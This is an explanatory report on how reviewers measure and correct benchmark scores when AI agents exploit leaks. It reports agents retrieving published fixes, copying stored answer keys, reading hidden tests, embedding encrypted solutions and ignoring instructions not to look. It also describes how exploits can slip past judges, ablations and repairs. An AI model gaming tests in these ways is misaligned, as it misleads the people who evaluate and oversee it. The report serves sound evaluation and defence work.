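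Jain's re-runs show that an agent can look up an answer it doesn't need. His auditing model reviewed the task and full transcript of each Opus 4.8 Max run without the pass/fail result. It found that the agent had taken the fix from the public web in 57% of runs and from the repository's history in 9%. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix.

That share and the two scores are enough for a rough estimate of how many of those passes depended on retrieval:

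- passes that involved retrieval: 0.63 × 87.1 = 54.9 percentage points
- points lost after sealing: 87.1 − 73.0 = 14.1
- share of the retrieved passes that the model may have reached anyway: (54.9 − 14.1) ÷ 54.9 = 74%

So Opus may have been able to pass about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix, though this estimate depends on several assumptions.

The 74% share assumes that, in the sealed run, Opus again passed every task it had passed without retrieval and passed none that it had originally failed. Agents vary too much between runs for either assumption to hold exactly. If a tenth of the passes without retrieval had failed in the sealed run, the share would rise to 80%. If three tenths of the original failures had passed, it would fall to 67%. These effects partly cancel, so this variation alone is unlikely to overturn the result.

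The auditor may have misjudged some runs, but such errors change the estimate fairly little because the loss of 14.1 points is calculated from the scores, not the auditor's judgments. The share would be 68% if only 50% of the successes had really involved retrieval, and 78% if 75% had.

Memorised fixes are a bigger problem for interpretation. Opus may have seen some of these fixes in training, and sealing the environment can't remove them from the model. The 74% is the share it could solve without looking anything up during the run, but it may have remembered some of those fixes rather than worked them out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called that benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. But SWE-bench Pro also uses real bugs with published fixes, so memorisation remains possible there.

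The 73.0% score would be too high if any retrieval got past the seal. It could also be too low, because blocking the web removes documentation and other legitimate help, which could make some tasks harder than intended. Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 provides a partial check, because it lost less than one point in the same strict harness. If the harness had broken many tasks, that model's score should have dropped more. However, the newer model may rely more on the web for legitimate work.

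The 14.1-point loss is also specific to Jain's prompts. He saw more attempts to find the answer when he told the model to work without stopping.

Sealing can also change how models compare. Jain reran 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers several programming languages. Four of them show the range:

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Points lost |
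|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, dropped from ninth place to last. On SWE-bench Pro it fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest loss in the study. Jain doesn't report how often Composer looked up fixes, so the 20.7-point drop can't be compared with that rate.

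### The same calculation for other models

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, report the figures for three more models. They ran each model three times on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, with the network on and then off, after cleaning the repository history. A panel of three language models judged whether each run had obtained outside help.

IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-source coding model, is a fifth case. Its developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but Wang and colleagues note that the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the repository's history. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a secondary review, the developers had tested it in outdated environments that exposed future commits. They reran it in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

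| Model | Claimed or open score | Points from passes with retrieval | Sealed score | Share possibly reachable anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 54.9 | 73.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 35.7 | 71.2% | 74% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 63.9 | 75.1% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 72.1 | 76.9% | 82% |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 | 81.4% | about 20 | 76.2% | about 74% |

The last column applies the Opus calculation to each row. Its values are probably a little high for the three models that Ludwig and colleagues tested, because their retrieval figures include fixes recalled from memory, which disconnecting the network doesn't prevent. The IQuest figure depends on an approximate share and on the developers' own re-run.

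The last two columns are fairly close in every row, as one would expect if agents looked up fixes on easy and hard tasks alike. A model that can solve 75% of all tasks on its own could then solve about 75% of those it looked up. If an agent searched only when stuck, that share would be much lower. So the three-quarters figure shouldn't be applied to a weaker model or a harder benchmark, where far more of the passes may depend on the looked-up answer.

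### Contract reviews with a stored answer key

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that a contract-analysis agent scored 100% on a suite of 47 test cases when it copied the stored results of earlier evaluations. In a clean environment, the same agent scored 68.1%, or 32 cases. Across six suites, the runs that used stored answers all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%, a gap of 11.1 to 64.7 percentage points.

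A perfect score could therefore come from an agent able to do nearly all of the work or from one able to do about a third of it. But the clean runs removed both the stored answers and the agent's tools. Some agents kept trying to call the missing tools and got stuck in loops until they were given a prominent instruction to stop, so the drop may include some failures unrelated to the answers. Deleting the stored answers but keeping the tools would have isolated the effect of the leak.

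These results also come from single runs on small suites. Repeating an unchanged suite typically moved the result by at most one case, which is almost 6 points in a suite of 17. That variation is too small to explain a drop from 100% to 35.3%, but it could matter for a drop to 88.9%.

### A leak with no detectable effect

Sometimes a leak makes no measurable difference. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in software libraries and asked agents to write tests that would expose them. The program that inserted the bugs sometimes left a backup of the correct file beside the altered one, so an agent could locate the bug by comparing the two.

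A search of the transcripts found commands that read these backups in 383 of 4,800 runs (8.0%). The researchers had run each combination of model, prompt and problem three times, and in 160 combinations the agent read a backup in some runs but not others. Comparing those runs, they detected no difference in the share of bugs the agents found (p = 0.31).

The backups may still have provided a modest benefit that went undetected. The search also counted every matching command, including any whose output the agent ignored. Even an agent that knew where the bug was had to write a test that failed on the faulty library and passed on the corrected one.

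Jing and colleagues deleted the backups and reran the affected work anyway. They replaced all three runs in a combination if any of them had read a backup, which came to 672 runs in total. Replacing only the flagged runs would have mixed results from two versions of the harness and kept any run in which the search had missed a leak. They describe the rerun as a hygiene measure, not a correction for inflated scores.

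### Striking out leaked passes without a re-run

Researchers have also corrected scores by removing suspect passes without rerunning the agent. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined the fixes that a GPT-4-based agent produced on SWE-bench. Some bug reports contained the solution in their description or discussion, so the agent received the answer as part of the task. Other fixes were wrong or incomplete but passed because the tests were weak.

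After the researchers filtered out these cases, the agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. On two curated versions of the benchmark, it fell from 18% to 9.33% and from 22.4% to 10.0%. About a third of the passes on each curated version involved a leaked solution, and most of the other suspect passes were wrong or incomplete fixes.

Removing an incorrect fix is fair because it should not have passed, but removing a correct one because its solution had leaked assumes that the agent would have failed without the leak. Jain's re-run contradicts that assumption for Opus 4.8 Max. The assumption may be closer to the truth for the GPT-4 agent, which was much weaker. To find out, a reviewer would have to delete the solution from each bug report and run the agent again.

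### Telling the agent not to look

Telling an agent not to look up solutions takes less work than blocking its access to them. Ludwig and colleagues tested such an instruction by adding a section to the end of the task prompt. The section told the agent to write its own solution and listed what was off limits, including the original project's website, future commits, hidden files and code remembered from training. It also warned that any solution based on outside help would be discarded.

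The researchers tried every combination of instruction and network access. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, two researchers also read the transcripts for 100 of the tasks and judged whether the agent had tried to get outside help and whether it had succeeded.

| Condition | Tried, by human judgement | Succeeded, by human judgement | Succeeded, by the model panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on, no instruction | 91% | 88% | 91% |
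| Network off, no instruction | 82% | 24% | 30% |
| Network on, with instruction | 33% | 33% | 10% |
| Network off, with instruction | 14% | 11% | 6% |

The panel counted successful exploits in 10% of runs with the instruction and 30% of runs with the network disconnected, which makes the instruction look more effective. Human judgement reverses the order, with 33% for the instruction and 24% for the disconnected network. The panel missed 23 of the 33 successes that the researchers found in runs with the instruction and an open network.

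The human figures don't show which method prevents more exploits. A difference of nine runs in a hundred could easily be chance, and the researchers gave priority to tasks whose results differed between conditions. The missed cases are more informative, because a reviewer who relies on an instruction also needs some way to tell when the agent disobeyed it. In 13 of those 33 runs, the panel didn't notice even an attempt.

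The instruction made Qwen try less often, but by human judgement every attempt it made with the network on succeeded. With the network off and no instruction, it tried in 82% of runs but couldn't download anything. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) summarises such research as finding that disabling the network doesn't remove the behaviour, while prompts that name the forbidden sources reduce it. That is right about attempts, but an ablation only has to keep the answer out of the submission, and a failed attempt to fetch it doesn't inflate the score.

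On average, the instruction brought scores close to those from runs with the network off. DeepSeek scored 73.4% with the network on and the instruction, and 71.2% with the network off and no instruction. GLM scored 75.3% and 75.1% under the same two conditions, and Qwen scored 76.9% under both. An instruction may therefore give a useful first estimate across hundreds of tasks. It gives much less assurance about a single disputed result, because the agent may have ignored the instruction in that run.

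An instruction can also affect behavior unrelated to the exploit. The wording here, "novel independent solution", might lead an agent to avoid the obvious fix because the maintainers probably used it too. With the network on, GLM's DeepSWE score fell from 65.5% to 59.9% after the researchers added the instruction. The panel had attributed passes to a successful exploit in only 3.2% of the original runs, so removing exploits is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The rest may be chance or a side effect of the wording.

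In one test on AgentPressureBench, explicit wording against exploits in the prompt reduced the share of exploitative runs from 100% to 8.3%. In another test, stronger pressure from the user to raise the score made the first exploit appear earlier, at round 4.08 on average instead of round 19.67. A prompt against exploits may therefore work less well when the user keeps demanding improvement.

Memorised code is the one source that an instruction can address but a sealed environment can't. The panel judged that Qwen had successfully used remembered code in 33.9% of its SWE-bench Multilingual runs with the network off. Adding the instruction reduced this to 8.7%. But the panel could detect recall only when the agent wrote about it, so the rate may have fallen partly because the agent stopped mentioning what it remembered. Tasks from private repositories, which Jain prefers, protect better because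 the model is much less likely to have seen their fixes.

Ludwig and colleagues conclude that instructions can complement a sandbox but can't replace one. If a task needs open access and the reviewer has to rely on an instruction, a planted file can show whether the agent obeys. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places solution and test files in the environment and records whether the agent opens them. Its instructions range from a general warning to an explicit ban. Each recorded access is real and doesn't have to be inferred from the transcript. An agent that leaves the planted files alone may still have found an answer elsewhere, so the recorded rate is a lower bound on how often agents look up answers.

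## Reading the gain that remains

Whether a reviewer deletes code, changes inputs or seals a source, the test produces an ablated score *A* to set beside the baseline score *B* and the claimed score *C*. The claimed gain is *C* − *B* and the residual gain is *A* − *B*. Dividing the residual gain by the claimed gain gives the share that survives:

surviving share = (*A* − *B*) ÷ (*C* − *B*)

The formula also works for running times, where lower is better, because both differences are then negative.

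### The share depends on the scale

In an invented example, a routine took 100 ms originally, 10 ms as submitted and 50 ms without its cache. The share of the gain that remains without the cache is 56% if the reviewer measures time saved, 30% if they measure the logarithm of the speedup, and 11% if they measure added runs per second.

| Scale | Claimed gain | Residual gain | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
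| Time saved per call | 90 ms | 50 ms | 56% |
| Logarithm (base 10) of the speedup | 1.00 | 0.30 | 30% |
| Extra calls completed per second | 90 | 10 | 11% |

Time saved is a useful measure for someone with a fixed amount of work. A million calls would take the original routine nearly 28 hours. The submission was expected to save 25 of those hours, but without the cache it saves about 14. Calls per second is more useful to the owner of a busy server, who expected capacity to rise from 10 requests a second to 100 but can handle only 20.

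Logarithms suit a claim such as "ten times faster" because speedups multiply. Going from 100 ms to 50 ms is a twofold speedup, and from 50 ms to 10 ms is fivefold, so together they make a tenfold speedup. Base-10 logarithms turn that product into a sum, 0.30 + 0.70 = 1. They also suit any benchmark that averages speedups with a geometric mean, since the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms.

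The same choice arises with error rates. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and goes back up to 5% after an ablation, 56% of the reduction remains in percentage points, but the improvement has shrunk from tenfold to twofold. The reviewer should choose the scale along with the threshold, before measuring, and report all three scores so that readers can calculate the remaining share on another scale.

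The cache alone could have produced the entire claimed gain, even though 56% of the gain survives without it. In the positive control, which added only the cache to the original routine, the run also took about 10 ms. The better computation alone produces 50 ms of the gain. The two contributions overlap because a call that returns a stored answer never runs the better computation. A report can therefore state that the submission keeps 56% of its time saving without the cache, but it would be misleading to credit the cache with only the other 44%.

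The share is also unreliable when the claimed gain is small. If a model's score rose from 70 to 72 and the ablated score is 71, half the gain remains, but a one-point error in the ablated score could make that none or all of it.

Some benchmarks cap their scores, which can hide a drop. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has one GPU and ten hours to train a base language model to do better on a chosen test. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) uses a smaller version that gives a score of 0 for matching the base model and 1 for matching or beating a reference model trained to follow instructions. Suppose the base model gets 20 on the test, the reference model 60 and the agent's model 75. If the agent's model gets 62 after the reviewer removes leaked examples and retrains it, its benchmark score is still 1. The reviewer can see the 13-point loss only in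 the raw test scores.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that leaves out the baseline. Its "Mislead gap" is the score obtained through a shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. The second score can come from an ablation, a re-run after a repair, a paired comparison that the benchmark's developers published, or a matched run that didn't use the leaked source. When none of these is available, the paper reports the exploit but no gap. It audits 2,385 runs and gives gaps for five cases, ranging from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

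The gap measures how much the score fell, but calculating the remaining gain also requires the baseline. If a score drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the gap is 0.4 whatever the baseline was. The remaining gain is 0.4 if the baseline was 0.1, and zero if it was 0.5.

The five comparisons also vary in quality. In one, a program had to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The generated data always listed causes before their effects, and a method that considered only earlier variables as causes scored 0.639 instead of 0.018. The researchers could isolate that ordering clue. The 0.447 gap comes from Frontier Science, a set of research problems, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403. Nobody assigned runs to these groups, so the gap may partly reflect other differences, such as how long the agent kept working.

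### Measuring in pairs

All three scores vary from one measurement to the next, so the residual gain needs an interval around it. For timings, the reviewer can usually narrow the interval by running the two versions back to back, because a temporary machine slowdown then tends to affect both.

Suppose another submission takes an average of 97 ms after its ablation, against a baseline of 100 ms. The reviewer has timed the two versions in eight pairs:

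| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (ms) | 96 | 104 | 99 | 108 | 93 | 101 | 106 | 93 | 100 |
| Ablated (ms) | 92 | 101 | 97 | 103 | 91 | 97 | 103 | 92 | 97 |
| Difference (ms) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 1.31 ms. The 95% interval for their mean is

3 ± 2.365 × 1.31 ÷ √8 = 3 ± 1.1 ms

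where 2.365 is the multiplier that Student's *t* distribution gives for eight pairs. The residual gain is therefore probably between 1.9 and 4.1 ms, which is small but clearly above zero. If the reviewer ignored the pairing and compared the two rows as separate groups, the interval would run from −2.8 to 8.8 ms, and the same sixteen timings would leave it unclear whether any gain remained.

Repeating the runs doesn't correct a comparison between two versions of a benchmark, because every repeat contains the same error. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, although the agents' ranking hardly changed. A reviewer who took the baseline from the old version and the ablated score from the new one could report a residual gain of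 12 points for an agent that hadn't improved.

### Why "no significant drop" is weak evidence

Suppose an agent's developers claim that a new version passes 30 of 50 tasks, up from 24, a gain of 12 percentage points. A reviewer blocks access to a leaked file and reruns the new version, which passes 27. Six tasks that had passed now fail, and three that had failed now pass. An exact test on the nine changed results gives *p* = 0.51, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the developers say the leak made no significant difference.

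The interval gives a different impression. With *b* tasks changing from pass to fail, *c* changing from fail to pass and *n* tasks in total, the drop is (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*, and its approximate standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

Here the drop is 6 points with a standard error of 5.9, so the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 18 points. That range includes both zero and the entire claimed gain of 12 points, so 50 tasks are too few to tell how much of the claimed gain, if any, came from the leak.

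To show that an exploit made no meaningful difference, the reviewer has to decide beforehand how small a difference would count as negligible, then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. If 18% of results change between runs, as they did here, an interval of ±3 points requires about 770 tasks. Few disputed results involve that many. With fewer tasks, the reviewer can run each one several times or report that the test didn't settle the question.

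*BAITBENCH* (2026) has a good example of a restrained conclusion. Its researchers tested whether agents would exploit shortcuts less often if they had to judge whether each of their experiments was valid. They matched 71 such runs to earlier runs with the same model, kind of task, dataset size and random seed. Because they had only two seeds for each combination of task and size, they concluded only that the extra reflection had not consistently reduced reward hacking, and declined to claim that it had no effect.

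### Why the best of many attempts falls on re-measurement

A result that involves no exploit can also lose part of its gain when somebody measures it again. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of a routine, times each once, and submits the fastest. All 20 take 80 ms on average, but individual timings vary with a standard deviation of 4 ms. The fastest of 20 such timings will be about 72.5 ms on average. When a reviewer times that version again, it will take about 80 ms. Against a baseline of 100 ms, the measured gain falls from 27.5 ms to 20 ms, a loss of 27%.

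In practice the versions also differ in quality, and the winner is usually both better and luckier than the rest. Only the luck disappears on re-measurement. Reviewers add to the problem when they choose to check surprisingly high scores, which are more likely than others to have benefited from luck.

The remedy is to measure the untouched submission again alongside the edited one. If the published time is 72.5 ms, but the untouched submission now takes 80 ms and the edited one takes 84 ms, the exploit saved 4 ms. Comparing the edited submission with the published time would give 11.5 ms.

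A reviewer who reruns the agent needs to allow it the same number of attempts as before. An agent that passes a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. If its developers reported the best of five and the reviewer allows only one, the expected pass rate drops from 83% to 30% even if the reviewer's changes had no effect.

### Four patterns and what to test next

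If the gain vanishes, the exploit may have supplied all of it, or the edit may have broken an honest part of the submission. The error log and the negative control help to tell which, because a damaged program often crashes, and an overly broad edit will also slow down the honest control or make it fail. The agent may also have stopped once the exploit worked, leaving no other work to measure. In that case, if the claim is about the agent, the next test is a fresh run. Its result is hard to predict, as became clear when the two PERFOPT-Bench stacks that had prepared answers for the sparse solver were rerun under stricter rules.

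A gain that partly survives the ablation is the easiest result to accept too quickly. The remaining gain may be legitimate, but it may also come from a second exploit, an incomplete edit or a baseline that ran unusually slowly. The reviewer should time the baseline again, remove all the suspected exploits at once and try new inputs. Even these tests can't rule out every explanation. For example, Opus 4.8 Max's remaining score in Jain's sealed re-run may include fixes that the model memorized during training.

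If removing the exploit doesn't change the gain, the exploit may have been harmless. The reviewer should run the positive control before concluding that, because the edit may not have taken effect, a redundant exploit may have replaced the one removed, or the test may have been too small to detect the loss.

An unchanged score can also be wrong. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes a task in which an agent matches orders with delivery records and sees a score equal to the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete. In one scripted case, the agent honestly recorded all six orders and marked them all complete, scoring 1.0, but it had made mistakes on three. Another agent could get the same score by completing three orders and leaving the other three out of its report. Putting the missing orders back would lower that agent's score to 0.5, while the honest agent's would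 stay at 1.0. If the score doesn't change, the next test may therefore be to check the work itself, here by comparing each recorded quantity with the delivery records.

A score below the baseline can result from random variation if the true residual gain is about zero. It can also occur because the edit damaged the submission, the reviewer's conditions are harder than the original ones, or the exploit left behind something harmful. For example, the causal-discovery method searches for a variable's causes only among the variables listed before it. If a reviewer shuffled the list without editing the method, it could not find about half of the true causes and might do worse than a method without that restriction. The reviewer should measure the baseline under the same new conditions and, if the submission still scores below it, remove the restriction from the code and score the method again.

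PostTrainBench's official scoring hides this pattern. If the agent's model does worse than the base model, PostTrainBench replaces its score with the base model's. That is fair to a user who could keep the base model, but a reviewer needs the original score. The replacement also raises averages. If training has no real effect and scores vary around the base score with a standard deviation of 2 points, counting every loss as zero produces an average gain of 0.8 points.

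### How to score a run that contained an exploit

A benchmark score averages many runs, and the reviewer has to decide how to treat those that passed by using an exploit. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each. It passes 60 without an exploit, passes 20 with one and fails 20.

| Treatment of the 20 exploited passes | Calculation | Score | Assumed honest pass rate on those 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
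| Count them as failures | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% | 0% |
| Discard them | 60 ÷ 80 | 75% | 75% |
| Accept them | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% | 100% |
| Re-run them, and 10 pass | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% | 50%, as measured |

If the score is meant to estimate what the agent can do honestly, every row follows from 60 + 20*q*, where *q* is the share of the exploited tasks that the agent would have passed without the exploit. The first three rules assume a value of *q*, while the re-run measures it. The re-run still assumes that the repair closed every route without making the tasks harder, and that the reviewer found all the exploited passes.

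Counting exploited passes as failures makes sense as a rule of conduct because it removes the reward for cheating, but it gives only a lower limit on ability, and often a pessimistic one. PostTrainBench adapts the rule to scores that aren't simply pass or fail. If its judge finds that an agent trained on the test data or substituted another model, the agent receives the base model's score. The run's residual gain is then zero, even if it also included honest training.

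Counting exploited passes is appropriate when the claim is about getting the grader to award a pass, or when the task's rules allow the method. A score that includes them is an upper limit on the intended skill.

Discarding the exploited runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. That is doubtful if agents turn to exploits when they are stuck. Suppose 60 of the 100 tasks are easy, and the agent passes 55 of them without the exploit and fails 5. On the 40 hard tasks, it passes 5 without the exploit, uses the exploit on 20 and fails 15. Discarding the exploited runs still gives 75% overall, but the pass rate on the remaining hard tasks is only 25%. If the reviewer calculates the pass rates for easy and hard tasks separately and weights them by the original number of tasks in each group, the score is 65%.

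*Hack-Verifiable Environments* uses a similar calculation for its "hack-free win rate", the share of games an agent wins among those in which it didn't hack. Its agents play several games in a row, and hacking often begins only after they have gained some experience. The researchers calculate the rate for each position in the sequence and then average those rates, so later positions count as much as earlier ones even if hacking excludes many of their games.

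CAISI suggests choosing the rule by how common the violations are. If they are rare, evaluators can find the affected runs and discard them. If they are common across many tasks, the scoring system can include a language-model judge that marks them as failures. This is sensible for rare violations because the choice then hardly matters. With one exploited pass in 100 attempts, the choice changes the score by at most one percentage point, which is the difference between counting that pass as a failure and accepting it. With 20, the difference is 20 points, and publishing both scores would be more informative than choosing one rule.

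The choice of rule can also change which of two models comes first. If a second model passes 65 tasks without exploiting any, it beats the first model by 65% to 60% when exploits count as failures, but loses under each of the other rules. Differences in cheating rates this large are plausible. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench measured rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

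All of these rules depend on knowing which passes involved an exploit. HackDetect, which Shao and colleagues built for their audit, flagged 29 of 38 Frontier Science runs that had copied from a source and 2 of 12 that had worked out the answer honestly. At those rates, it would flag about 15 of the 20 exploited passes in the example and 10 of the 60 honest ones. Counting every flagged pass as a failure would give a score of 55%, which is below even the strictest correct figure. About two in five flags would be wrong, compared with only 2 of 31 on the researchers' own runs, mainly because most of those runs had copied. Twelve honest runs are too few to estimate the error rate well, but a judge's flags will generally be less reliable where most runs are honest.

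The same caution applies to the 1,000 Terminal-Bench trials that Harbor, the framework for running that benchmark, offers for testing judges. Only 154 of them are clean, so a judge that was right about nearly all its flags there could still wrongly flag many trials in an honest leaderboard entry.

### Terminal-Bench's zero and the right to challenge it

Under the policy for the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, a trial that involves reward hacking, such as finding the solution on the internet, counts as a failure and receives a reward of 0. Submitters have to provide a full record of every passing trial. A judge agent reviews all of these records, and submitters can challenge its findings. The organisers promised to publish the judge so that developers could check their own runs before submitting them.

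The right to challenge matters under the zero rule because an honest pass that the judge mistakes for an exploit stays a failure unless somebody objects. If it were re-run in a sealed environment, it would probably pass again. However, challenges correct only false accusations, since developers have no reason to report exploits that the judge missed, so they will tend to raise scores.

The policy treats cheating by the submitter separately. If a developer alters the benchmark to gain an advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks, the organisers take down the whole submission and decide case by case whether to allow another. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, had uploaded the test folder for each task, which the company claims was an accident. The organisers removed the agent from the leaderboard and invited QuantFlow to resubmit. In several trials, ForgeCode's agent had downloaded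 the solution and copied it into its own instruction file, and the organisers changed the rewards for those trials to 0.

A third case shows why correcting one problem at a time may not be enough. OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, had run with altered time limits. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OpenBlock reran it with the correct limits and it returned to first place, so the altered limits seemed not to explain its position. The organisers later removed OB-1 because its program contained encrypted solutions. If the version that returned to first place already contained them, its score in the rerun came at least partly from an exploit that nobody had yet removed.

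The newer Terminal-Bench 4.0 requires new runs after a change to the agent's environment, such as a new prompt, tool or resource limit. After a change to the verifier, including one that eliminates a reward hack, it requires only regrading the existing runs. Regrading is a replay, so if the agent stopped as soon as its exploits succeeded, regrading would set *q* in the earlier formula close to zero, and only a fresh run could measure it.

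### GPT-5.6 Sol and three time horizons

In June 2026, the choice of rule made it impossible to give a firm estimate of the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the model before its release. METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent framework. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

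| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. In the example of 100 tasks, the equivalent scores were 80% and 60%. A time horizon is far more sensitive because it depends heavily on results from the longest tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if there are some tasks the model can't do. Accepting the exploited passes removes many of the failures that would set that limit, and discarding those passes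 left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

These estimates are imprecise even without a dispute over cheating. Lee notes that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, around an estimate of 12 hours. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is narrower, at 5 to 40 hours, but it is based on counting every cheating attempt as a failure. If the model could have completed some of those tasks without cheating, its true horizon could be well above 40 hours. The three estimates also depend on METR having identified the cheating attempts correctly.

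METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added tasks to its suite that would take people far longer than those in the original. More long tasks should make the upper limit easier to estimate. But if a model passes a long task by cheating, METR would still need to close the exploit and have the model attempt the task again to decide how to count it.

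## How an ablation can wrongly clear a result

Removing an exploit and scoring the result again doesn't always reveal gaming. A second exploit may have the same effect as the first, the agent may reach the same answer in another way, or the new tests may share a flaw with the old ones. In each case the score doesn't drop, so the submission looks legitimate.

### Two exploits that cover for each other

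Two exploits are redundant if either one alone yields the full score. In the order-matching task in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, the score is the share of orders in the agent's report that it has marked complete. Suppose there are four orders and the agent does the work for only three. If it drops the fourth from its report and also marks it complete, the exploits are redundant because either one would have given it the full score.

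| What the reviewer undoes | Orders in the report | Marked complete | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| The removal from the report | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| The false completion mark | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

A reviewer who tested the two exploits separately would clear both. This run is invented, but the paper's own labelling rule would wrongly list it as an unsuccessful attempt, because the rule counts an exploit as successful only if undoing that exploit alone lowers the score. The labelling program also calculates the score with both exploits undone, but uses it only to report how much the score was inflated. For this run, it would report an inflation of 0.25 despite labelling the attempt unsuccessful.

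With three redundant exploits, the score would hold even after the reviewer removed two. If the reviewer knows all the suspects, they can remove them all and then put each one back on its own. An exploit that restores the full score by itself was enough to produce it, even if removing only that exploit had no effect. Testing three suspects this way takes four measurements, while testing every combination of removals takes seven. If the score falls when all three are gone but no single one restores it, the exploits may depend on each other, and the reviewer can put them back in pairs.

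A second exploit that nobody suspects is harder to deal with. One sign of it is that the honest code still doesn't run after the reviewer removes the first exploit. The invented routine, for example, kept its answers both in memory and in a file. With the memory cache deleted, it took 12 ms instead of 10 ms, which looks like a clean result. But a counter on the real computation would have stayed at zero, showing that the answers still came from somewhere else. The reviewer should therefore check both that the exploit has stopped and that legitimate work now produces the answer.

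### A closed route and an open channel

When an agent looks up its answers, the redundancy is often in the environment. The same hidden test or published fix may be available in several places, so an agent that finds one copy missing can use another.

Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, studied this problem in September 2026. They judged 3,810 recorded runs that had received full marks. The runs came from 29 cohorts, each with one model's runs on one of five benchmarks. A program first searched each run for warning signs such as reading the repository's history, contacting outside sites or touching the grader's files. A language model then decided whether the agent had earned the pass, and a second model argued the opposite case. If they disagreed, another model decided. These disagreements changed the verdict in 7.9% of cases.

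The judges treated a pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it. This rule protects honest runs, but it also clears any exploit that leaves no trace in the record. Across all the cohorts, the judges confirmed violations on 196 tasks, counted separately for each model. On another 117, they judged the pass unearned but found too little evidence of deliberate exploitation.

The researchers then repaired three tasks, two from SWE-bench Pro and one from another benchmark. For each, they made the smallest edit that would block the exploit, rebuilt the task, replayed the recorded exploit and had agents attempt the task again. They put any new passes through the same judging process.

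They distinguish two results of such a repair. *Route closure* means the recorded exploit no longer retrieves the protected information. *Empirical channel closure* means that none of a stated number of new attempts, made with stated agents and harnesses, reaches that information by any route. A repair can achieve route closure without empirical channel closure.

In one of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, the judges had disagreed about whether the original pass was a violation, and the researchers blocked the recorded Git command only as a precaution. The replay then failed as intended, so the task counted as fixed by the usual standard, even though a copy of the withheld test had survived this first repair.

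The surviving copy was elsewhere in the task's *image*, the packaged file system from which every run starts. The replay could not reveal it because the recorded agent had never needed to look there. One of seven fresh attempts read the copy. The researchers then deleted it, and none of the few attempts that followed reached the protected material.

The researchers could easily have missed the second copy. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding it, three fresh attempts would all miss it 63% of the time. Only with 20 attempts would that chance fall below 5%. The few clean attempts after the final repair are weak evidence on their own that the leak was gone. Better evidence is that the researchers knew which file had leaked and removed it. Searching the image for a distinctive line of the hidden test would have found the copy without running an agent.

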